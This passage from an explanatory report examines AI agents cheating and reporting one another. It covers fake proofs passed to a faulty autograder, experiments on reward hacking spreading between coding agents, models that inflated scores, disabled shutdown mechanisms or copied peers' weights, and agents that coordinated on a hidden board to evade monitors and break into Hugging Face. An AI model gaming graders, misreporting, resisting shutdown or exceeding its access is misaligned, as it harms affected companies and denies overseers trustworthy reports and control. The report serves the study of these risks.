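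Agents reacted differently to reading the fakes. Prover-mu and prover-beta both studied them, but prover-mu concluded that nobody was enforcing the rule, and prover-beta concluded that somebody should enforce it. They may have opened different files, or been in different situations when they read them. The researchers could remove these differences by freezing the library as it stood ten minutes into the cheating and giving an identical copy to 100 new agents that could not communicate. Given Vaid's results for coding agents, what an agent reads is probably part of the explanation here too.

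An agent's own notes could then widen a small initial difference. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents for several months to see whether they became individuals or remained "interchangeable instances of one model". What they produced on their own initiative was almost impossible to tell apart in early April and most distinct in mid-May, but they continued to sound alike when they chatted with each other on Discord. DeepMind's agents kept research journals and memory files, which could have had a similar effect, although they had 84 minutes rather than six weeks.

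### Suspicion and theatre

Published accounts quote only one agent, Prover-phi, as suspecting a test. Such a suspicion could lead an agent to behave well because it thinks researchers are watching, or to cheat because it thinks the situation is artificial and nobody will be harmed. Prover-phi objected, but other agents with the same suspicion might have cheated. The researchers could search all 38 agents' journals for similar remarks and check whether the whistleblowers or the cheats made them more often.

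The conference setting may have had a broader influence. The researchers told the agents to cooperate, but Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka report that the agents began to act like rivals at an embittered academic conference. Both suggest that this happened because developers train models mainly to communicate with people, and what a model learns that way may not carry over reliably when it deals mostly with other agents, so it can slip into role-play and rivalry. One line from prover-beta's message to its peers, quoted by The Next Web, could come from a novel about a university: "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" Language models learn from human writing, in which stories about academic fraud contain swindlers, reluctant accomplices and outraged colleagues. Agents continuing such a story might fill all three roles, which would explain both their tone and why they behaved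 differently.

Prover-rho's conduct fits the role-play explanation less well. It tested the flaw before complaining and proposed a fix in its technical report, though playing the role required neither. Still, an agent can do useful work while playing a role.

Some independent evidence suggests that Gemini models are prone to drama. In the AI Village, an experiment anyone can watch, agents from several companies pursue broad goals over weeks. Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular observers with no connection to the project, call the Gemini models its "resident tragedians" in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. Gemini 2.5 Pro once led the other agents in a week of debugging that produced a list of 26 supposed bugs, which the Village's director explained were mainly the agents' own mistakes.

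On the last day of a chess tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the Village's help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs". The staff told it to do its best with workarounds. Gemini accused them of not taking its report seriously, called their behaviour "deeply disappointing" and quit. Prover-beta and prover-rho also complained to the organisers and then stopped work, though the flaw they reported was real. The later Gemini 3 Pro treated ordinary chores as military operations and suspected that it might be in a test, much as prover-phi did.

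Perhaps some of the DeepMind agents would have accused their peers even if no one had cheated. A run with a sound autograder would show how often agents make false accusations. If they made many of them, the 24 whistleblowers would be weaker evidence that the model can recognise fraud.

The Village observations can't settle this. Kozobarich and Horwitz call their own post "far from a rigorous or scientific document", and they watched earlier models than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that DeepMind used. They also suspect that some of the "thoughts" they saw were summaries written by a smaller model. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a profile on the site that hosts the Village, describes a calmer model, a "tireless implementer" that tends to announce success too early and that once declared an emergency over a code change, then took the blame. Even the older model looks more sober in AI Digest's *Gemini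 3 Pro*, which describes a self-appointed senior engineer that runs integrity checks. Claude models wrote both profiles, and the site warns that they may contain errors.

A temperament that all 100 agents shared cannot explain why they split, though it could explain why the objectors were so loud and perhaps why objecting spread. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw usually trusting Claude models gradually adopt the Geminis' belief that the Village's software was broken. A few indignant agents in the DeepMind run may likewise have persuaded others to object.

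### What the repeated runs show

Neither tbreak nor The Next Web reports how many independent runs the split recurred in, or how large each group was in those runs.

The recurrence rules out a single freak run, but the behavior could still be an effect of this particular model, prompt or autograder if every run used the same three. Another model might behave quite differently. According to Newsroom America, the six models in Vaid's experiments varied widely in how easily a colleague's shortcut influenced them.

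Results for each run would help distinguish the explanations. If 38 informed agents decided independently, each with a 37% chance of cheating, the share who cheated would fall between about 29% and 45% in roughly two runs out of three. Much larger swings, such as 10% in one run and 80% in another, would suggest that agents were following whichever example or warning reached them first. If number theorists were most of the cheats in every run, personas would be the likely cause.

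A case study like this one can prove that a behaviour is possible and suggest its causes, but it can't measure how much each contributed, because the agents' personas, problems, reading and timing all varied at once. It also can't separate the model's tendencies from the effects of the set-up. Critics of another recent study, in which AI agents protected one another, made a similar objection, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

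The agents' own explanations are useful but not decisive, because the reason an agent writes down may not be what led it to act. Prover-mu's explanation is fairly credible because it had already seen fakes succeed when it called the warning a bluff. Other agents may have come up with their reasons after acting.

### Are "whistleblower" and "cheat" the right words?

A human whistleblower is usually an insider who reports wrongdoing out of conscience and at some personal risk. A cheat knowingly breaks a rule to gain an advantage. Both words describe a motive as well as an act, and people disagree about whether language models have motives in the human sense.

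There is a good case for using these words anyway. The instructions banned fake proofs, and at least one agent that submitted them called its own conduct cheating. Prover-rho had a working exploit and reported it instead of using it. A more neutral phrase, such as "agents that produced objection messages", would leave out that the messages were about a broken rule and asked for specific remedies. With these words, anyone who runs such a system can also see who broke the rules and who reported it, which is what they most need to know.

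These labels can mislead because they suggest a stable character. No agent risked a job or a friendship by speaking up, and some may have objected only when there was nothing left to win. Prover-zeta and prover-iota both cheated and reported the flaw, so either label could apply to each of them. The labels also imply that the group contained 24 agents of one kind and 14 of another, when chance might have sorted identical agents into those roles.

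Words like "whistleblower" fairly describe what an agent did in one run, but they don't explain why it did so or predict what it would do in the next. A company that wanted more whistleblowers could not get them just by copying prover-beta's weights, because prover-theta had the same weights and behaved differently. The company would also need to reproduce whatever made prover-beta object, which nobody has yet identified.

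## Do controlled experiments show that cheating spreads?

Controlled experiments show that cheating spreads, at least among AI agents that write code. In experiments published since DeepMind's paper, agents that rarely cheated on their own usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, and many copied cheats that had visibly failed. But some models almost never copied cheats, and cheating died out in some groups where agents could often do the work honestly.

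DeepMind's run couldn't separate the possible causes of the cheating, but an experimenter can do so by showing many copies of an agent the same work, changing one detail for some of them, and counting how many cheat in each group.

### Tests that honest code must fail

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. He fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. At least four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below are for Luna unless another model is named.

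The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a public set built to catch cheating. It takes ordinary problems with automatic tests and changes the tests to contradict the task. For example, if the correct answer to a counting problem is 2, the altered test might accept only 3. Correct code fails that test, so an agent whose code passes every test must have broken the rules. Researchers can therefore count cheats without guessing what an agent intended.

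Vaid's instructions banned any attempt to get around a test and allowed agents to stop and explain why they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could also submit correct code and accept that it would fail. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then checked them without knowing which version of the experiment each one came from.

### The effect of seeing a cheat

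When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the grader had accepted it. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated even though the record was empty.

Learning how the grader worked, rather than being in a team, led many agents to cheat. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated (44%). When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did (6%). The ban on cheating was the same in both cases.

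In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats arose on their own, presumably more often on problems where cheating was easy, so the agents that saw one may also have had easier opportunities to cheat.

Vaid avoided this problem in later experiments by planting cheats in the record himself. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats:

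| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example produced most of the effect. It appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two small models whose weights anyone can download.

Unlike the other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. With only 84 cases, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4%, but it is clearly far below the other models' rates.

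One early result fits less well with the other evidence that cheating spreads. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and presenting the snippet as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. Who wrote the cheat may matter, because in another experiment agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that agents had written but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. Most of the later experiments used cheats that real agents had produced.

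### Permission or imitation?

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both how to cheat and that the grader allowed it. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only its label. The label wouldn't matter if agents needed only a method, while agents looking only for permission would ignore a cheat that the grader had rejected.

The odds of copying a cheat were about 22 times higher when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later disallowed. Yet most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. In one version, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalised, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

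The label seems to have worked as permission to copy rather than as evidence that the code passed, since agents could run the visible tests themselves. In their written reasoning, many also cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying. An agent's stated reasons can be incomplete, so the label experiments are stronger evidence.

Other small edits varied widely in their effects. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record was "for information only" reduced cheating only slightly, from 86% to 80%, while adding a note that the test was faulty cut it to 44%. For Luna, the same note reduced cheating only from 95% to 81%. The note gave agents good reason to think that the earlier acceptance was a mistake, but most Luna agents still copied the cheat.

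Vaid also trained a detector to recognise when Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model whose internal activity researchers can read, had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the model's activity scored 0.49 for an accepted cheat and 0.35 for the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this adds only modest support to the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission.

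### When a reviewer rejects the cheat

Vaid tested whether agents would still cheat after seeing cheats that a better grader had rejected. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, almost all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated (34%).

That is much lower than the rate for accepted cheats, but about five times the 7% for lone agents in the first experiment. The reviewer did its job almost perfectly, but cheating still spread because the next agent could read the rejected code.

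The habit also carried over to new work. Agents solved one problem with a record that showed an accepted cheat, then a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Among new agents that took over with only a predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, so ordinary notes passed on little of the habit. But the cheating agents in DeepMind's study had deliberately saved their method for reuse, so their notes may have been more likely to spread cheating.

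### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission had a label.

Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of the two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

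Only six agents in each network, about 3% of those being tested, could see the planted cheater's work, so most of the 11% who cheated must have started for some other reason. Vaid ran a further experiment to find out why. Team size alone had almost no effect. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated. Seeing honest work fail may therefore lead agents to cheat even when no other agent has shown them how.

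On the second problem, all 3,055 agents (a third of those in the experiment) followed the rule, even though each network again contained a planted cheat. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem. The 2% figure for agents without a cheating neighbour may also be low partly because it includes the second problem.

### Why warnings worked less well after acceptance

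DeepMind's whistleblowers warned their peers, but the cheating continued. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents could be very effective. When a record contained one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to 2 after two warnings. In the networks, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds later if the honest agents said nothing, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

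The effect of a warning depended on where it appeared. A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. A note above an honest agent's code in the record, explaining why that agent had stopped, had almost no effect (78 of 84 cheated, compared with 81 without it). A chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference either, perhaps because working code was already enough to persuade other agents.

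Labelling a cheat in the record as accepted made warnings much less effective. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% cheated when it was labelled as accepted.

Part of the difference comes from how many agents cheat without a warning. In the chat experiment, the warning cut the odds of cheating from 54:30 to 18:66, or to about a seventh. It also cut the odds to about a seventh after a cheat had been accepted, but nearly every agent copies an accepted cheat. If 81 of 84 agents would cheat without a warning, the odds are 27:1, and a seventh of that is still nearly 4:1, or about four agents in five.

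The acceptance probably also made the warning less believable. Across all the experiments with unlabelled cheats, warnings cut the odds of cheating to about a twenty-fifth, a much larger effect than they had after a cheat was accepted. Seeing a cheat accepted gives an agent evidence that nobody enforces the rule, and a warning only reminds it of that rule, which it has already read. Prover-mu reasoned this way when it decided that DeepMind's threat was a bluff.

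Advance warnings from the people running a system may work better. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread between agents, such as a devotion to whales or a belief that AI should dominate humans. When they planted such ideas in teams of agents, a brief warning in the instructions made agents almost immune. Vaid's agents were also instructed not to cheat, and most of those that saw a cheat accepted cheated anyway. But their instructions gave only a general rule and didn't warn them that a teammate might try to lead them astray.

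### Which models copied cheats?

Vaid didn't test any Gemini model, so his results aren't direct evidence about the one in DeepMind's run. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*.

Hu's team, based at Meta and Duke University, first produced agents that cheated without being asked to. They trained small open models on documents about how a testing system worked, then rewarded them for passing a grader with known weaknesses, which the models learned to exploit. Control models given only the documents or only the rewards rarely cheated and passed on almost no cheating.

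The researchers then showed the trained models' accepted submissions to agents without that training. The instructions described a team that, much like DeepMind's, shared a library of solutions that had passed the automatic grader. The examples were for other problems, so an agent could copy the strategy but not the answer. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 such submissions by hand, and all were cheats.

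The table shows how often some of the models cheated after seeing five accepted submissions. One of the two kinds of cheat looked like ordinary supporting code, while the other looked out of place.

| Model | Inconspicuous cheat | Conspicuous cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 9% |
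| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models most likely to copy cheating. Models usually cheated more often after more examples. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, cheated 52% of the time after three examples and 85% after ten.

Most of the smaller open models stayed near zero, but this may be because they were too weak to recognise or reproduce a cheat, rather than because they were unwilling to use one.

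Cheating also spread through advice. When a model trained to cheat wrote a plan in ordinary language and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned it into code, Gemini cheated on 13% to 20% of problems, compared with at most 1% when the plan came from an ordinary model. An agent can therefore pick up another agent's strategy without seeing its code. In DeepMind's run, the exploit similarly spread through both messages and the library.

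### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues next tested whether cheating would continue after the agent trained to cheat was gone. They arranged six ordinary agents in a chain. The first saw submissions from the trained cheater, and each later agent saw only accepted submissions from the agent before it.

Over the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. Cheating often persisted on problems that a model could solve honestly no more than half the time, and it grew when the model was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheat was the conspicuous one.

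The cheats changed along the Gemini chain. Agents wrapped them in more normal-looking code and added comments justifying them, although no one had asked the agents to make the cheats more convincing. The justifications became more frequent and more persuasive. The sixth agent's cheats were far more likely to spread than the original ones. Qwen3-235B cheated 12% of the time after seeing five submissions from the trained model, and 67% of the time after seeing five from the sixth Gemini agent.

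The team's Theorem 5.1 gives a condition for growth. Let x be the share of cheats among one agent's accepted submissions, and suppose that x is small. The next agent sees k of those submissions, so the chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and u the chance that it produces an accepted submission when it sees none. The next agent then produces accepted cheats at a rate of about kxθ and other accepted work at a rate of about u. The new share of cheats is therefore about kxθ/u, which is the old share multiplied by

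R = kθ/u.

A small share of cheats grows from one agent to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. The formula resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease, except that it also accounts for honest successes, which lower the share of cheats.

The team estimated R at 3.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, with five examples and comments justifying the cheat. At that rate, if 2% of one agent's accepted work were cheats, about 7% of the next agent's would be. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 6.34, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the whole interval is above 1, which indicates growth. Without the justifying comments, R was below 1.

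The team then tested whether more honest work would stop cheating from growing. They added genuine solutions to the pool that supplied the next agent's examples, and calculated that cheating should start to decline once the added solutions made up about 53% of the pool. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent.

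This helps explain why DeepMind's run changed so suddenly. After 12:15 the remaining problems included nearly all the unsolved conjectures, so u must have been close to zero. If agents could solve only 1% of them honestly and each looked at five examples, R would exceed 1 even if only one agent in 400 copied a cheat it had seen. The theorem doesn't describe DeepMind's library exactly, because the 37 genuine solutions stayed there and agents chose which files to open. It also assumes that agents cheat only after seeing an example, but prover-theta cheated without one. Still, it shows how a library could stay mostly honest while the problems were easy and then fill with cheats once they became hard, even with the same agents.

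### The benefits and costs of code review

Hu's team tested two kinds of review on agents following plans from a model trained to cheat. In one, self-review, the agent checked whether its own code really solved the problem before submitting it. This reduced cheating in every model tested, but most still cheated sometimes.

A separate AI reviewer did better. Every model tested as a reviewer reduced the number of cheats that got through, and several let through none or almost none. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers missed more cheats when they could see that the code had passed its tests. Passing the tests seems to make a cheat more credible to both reviewers and other coding agents.

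The theorem shows how good a reviewer must be if agents see only the submissions it approves. Review multiplies R by the ratio of the reviewer's approval rate for cheats to its approval rate for other accepted work. That ratio must be under about 0.29 to bring an R of 3.40 below 1. A reviewer that approves 90% of genuine solutions could therefore approve up to about 26% of cheats and still make cheating decline.

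This is a surprisingly low bar, given that a third of the agents still cheated when Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 cheat in 172. The difference is that the theorem assumes the next agent never sees rejected code, whereas Vaid left it in the record. Together the results suggest that hiding rejected cheats may matter as much as catching them, although Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested this by removing them from his record.

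### Why the papers rank models differently

The two papers seem to disagree about which companies' models are more trustworthy. In Vaid's experiments the OpenAI models copied readily and Claude never cheated. In Hu's, Claude Opus 4.7 copied up to 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because no model was tested for copying in both. Vaid used Claude Opus 5.5, which was released after the two Opus models in Hu's experiments. Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, so the lack of copying by Opus 5.5 may continue that improvement. Hu's team also didn't test any of the OpenAI models that Vaid used.

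The instructions also differed. Vaid explicitly banned cheating, while Hu's team just asked agents to solve the problems. Wording can greatly affect how often a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible problems under loose instructions but on only 1% when told to stop and report any faulty test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same strict instructions, so wording can also change which models cheat most. Claude Opus 4.7 might have copied much less if Hu's team had forbidden it to cheat.

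The experiments also differ in whether honest work could succeed. In Vaid's, correct code always failed, while in Hu's a good programmer could pass honestly. In a separate experiment, Hu's team let agents revise code that had failed and told them which tests it had failed. GPT-5.5 had almost never copied on its first attempt, but it cheated in as many as 29% of these cases. OpenAI's models may therefore look better in Hu's main experiment partly because it didn't force them to fail.

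Hu's team points out that a model could also look honest because it is unable to cheat. Vaid thinks this is unlikely to explain Opus 5.5's behavior, since the model correctly identified and reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

Work outside coding suggests that no single ranking of models would apply in every setting. GPT-5.4 did not adopt the idea of AI supremacy in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, but it copied accepted cheats in Vaid's. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had 12 models choose office suppliers under an environmental regulation that made the legal options nearly twice as expensive. Under identical conditions, the models obeyed between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time, and different pressures led different models to break the rule. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule, but it obeyed only 34% of the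 time when told that breaking the rule carried a small, unlikely fine.

At that level of enforcement, with the rule worded more neutrally, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time. This rose to 92% when it was told that another company had been fined. A good score in one experiment may not carry over to another, so a company choosing a model needs to test it under the rules, incentives and examples it will encounter in use.

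### How far the results apply to DeepMind's run

The experiments make DeepMind's account of the spread much more credible. They show that an accepted cheat in a shared library can cause other agents to cheat, that Gemini 3.1 Pro is prone to copying, and that cheating can outlast the agent that started it. They also support Vaid's explanation that the whistleblowers failed because warnings become much less effective after a system has accepted a cheat. DeepMind's autograder accepted the fakes automatically, so the honest agents could warn their peers only afterwards. But many peers never read the warnings. Vaid's experiments largely avoided this problem by putting the messages in a team chat.

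Planting a cheat is a fair way to study what happens after the first cheat, but not how often a first cheat appears. In the DeepMind study, Prover-theta found the autograder's flaw unprompted. The closest comparison is the first round of Vaid's team experiment, where 33% of the agents cheated without seeing an example. But the faulty test in that experiment was in plain view, whereas the DeepMind agents had to discover that their autograder could be fooled, so we can't use that rate to estimate how often a group of agents would find such a flaw.

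The copying rates don't transfer directly either. In DeepMind's run, 37% of the agents not classed as unaware cheated, about half the 73% that Hu's team found for the same model and the inconspicuous cheat. The ban in DeepMind's instructions and the whistleblowers' warnings may have held some agents back. But the cheats also differed, and some of DeepMind's agents may have learned of the flaw only when no problems were left to take. Neither Vaid nor Hu's team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with both an accepted cheat and a clear rule against copying it, which would be the most useful comparison.

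Unlike DeepMind's agents, the coding agents also weren't racing one another for credit. Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest that a race could make cheating more likely. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the fine for breaking a rule was small, none of the 12 models they tested obeyed the rule more than 9% of the time. On the other hand, Vaid's agents knew that honest code would fail, while a DeepMind agent could still hope to find a real proof.

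The experiments provide much less evidence about the whistleblowers than about the cheats. Vaid planted the agents that gave warnings and had a model write their messages from a fixed prompt, so he measured how other agents responded to a warning, not how often an agent would decide to give one. His agents could report a faulty test, as Opus 5.5 did, but that is a complaint about the task, not an accusation against a teammate.

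## Do AI agents usually report one another?

Most evidence from outside DeepMind's run suggests that AI agents don't usually report one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a hidden message board while they looked for ways to cheat on a test, and investigators found none that told a human. In laboratory tests that spring, models that had to assess other models often falsified the results to save those models from shutdown.

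An agent that sees another misbehave can tell its peers, who can refuse to join in; the humans in charge, who can stop the run or repair the system; or outsiders such as regulators and journalists, who can act when the people in charge don't. The whistleblowing agents in DeepMind's study warned their peers and tried to reach the organisers. The published accounts mention no attempt to contact anyone else.

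### Models that protected other models

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the laboratory study with colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company called OpenBrain (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The instructions did not suggest preventing the shutdown.

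An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, describes the scenarios in more detail. In one, the model scored 20 of its colleague's answers against a pass mark, and the researchers had made sure the colleague deserved to fail. In another, it moved recent files off a server that was about to shut down, and the file with its colleague's weights was too old to qualify. The model also saw a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

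Song's team first tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese models GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All seven protected their peers at least some of the time. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought humans were watching. The conference version of the paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5, which also protected its peers.

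Google's models had the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97%. Models also protected models that had been uncooperative, though less often. Having another model present made most models more likely to protect themselves too. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone.

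Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to the other model's shutdown. It called the tasks unethical and argued that the model deserved an appeal, so a supervisor would have known that it was not complying.

In this study, humans asked one model to report on another and often got a false report, which is worse than no report. But the model being judged had only done poor work, without breaking a rule or taking anything from the model judging it, and an honest report would have ended its existence. The cheating agents in DeepMind's study broke an explicit rule, took problems from honest agents and stood to lose only the credit for a fake proof.

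Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in DeepMind's run, reported its peers there but protected a peer in tests by Song's team. The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in two ordinary tools for building agents, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied its peer's weights in them. So neither loyalty nor a readiness to report can be a fixed trait of the model.

### Did the set-up produce the result?

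Critics told Axios that the results might reflect the structure of the experiment, and that the models might have recognised that they were in a simulation. Others objected that the study treated the models too much like people. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, said a more robust view was that the models were "just doing weird things".

Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive and that "peer-preservation" described only the outcome. That answers the complaint about treating models like people, but it doesn't show whether the same outcome would occur outside an invented company.

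In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers reported that models rarely schemed to protect themselves unless their prompts stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language, which partly addresses the concern that the wording caused the behavior. The tests in ordinary agent tools also help a little because the software was real, but the company, the failing colleague and the shutdown were still fictional.

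The replication supports the general finding but not the exact rates. It covered five of the models, and in most scenarios they again protected colleagues more when those colleagues had been cooperative. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20, and Song's team also got different results when they reran that model. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, so the 99.7% figure shouldn't be treated as a stable property of it.

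To test whether models favour other AIs, the replication also replaced the failing AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how often the model bent the rules. Solidarity among AIs is therefore a poor explanation for the rule-bending. A general reluctance to cause harm, or a habit of leniency learned from human writing, would fit the result better.

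Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. When that model protected a colleague, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of its written reasoning, according to the AI model that classified the transcripts.

### The hidden message board

OpenAI's agents attacked a real company rather than a fictional one: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. They then worked together to fool the program they believed would score them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems largely to look for clues about how that program worked.

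Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

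Other reports give different numbers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* refers to "thousands" of agents on the board, while *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) gives an exact figure close to METR's. OpenAI published no count but said METR's was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some of the confusion may arise because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and most had no part in the incident.

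Many of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The attack didn't help the agents' scores, because they already had a way to produce correct answers and were trying to defeat a further check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

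### Did any agent object or tell a human?

A few agents objected, but METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found none that tried to alert a human to the hacking or cheating. Between three and six agents, at most about one in 200, considered it. If the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board had objected at the same rate as the 38 DeepMind agents not classed as unaware, about 750 would have protested.

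The agents that considered telling a human gave different reasons for not doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, and didn't look for one. That excuse is weak, because their group was breaking into another company's servers and they could presumably have found a way to leave an engineer a note. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

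The agents kept silent about the attack even though they often wrote that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another that wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

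Those are examples, not a full count of objectors. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The rest, at most about 50, may have disapproved or may have been working on something else.

One objection did stop an agent. The agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it had apparently found the stolen credentials that made the attack possible, so it objected to deceiving a person but not to hacking a company.

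The veto succeeded where DeepMind's whistleblowers failed because the agents on OpenAI's board had agreed that a peer could stop a plan. But they policed one another mainly to protect shared projects and help the cheating run smoothly. For example, agents complained when others overwrote their work or, as one put it, "ignored our pause requests".

METR's count of agents that considered telling a human could be too low. The investigators relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These AI readers made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. An actual warning would have been harder to miss than a passing thought, because somebody would have received the warning. OpenAI says it discovered the activity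 after one of its own security alerts on 19 July, 11 days after the main message board appeared.

### The wiki

OpenAI's agents had used a public website in much the same way earlier in the year. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they spent roughly two months on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site about programming, where they shared ways to cheat on their tests and hide from human monitors. An OpenAI spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*.

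The number of agents is even less certain here. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents chose those names themselves, and one agent could have used several.

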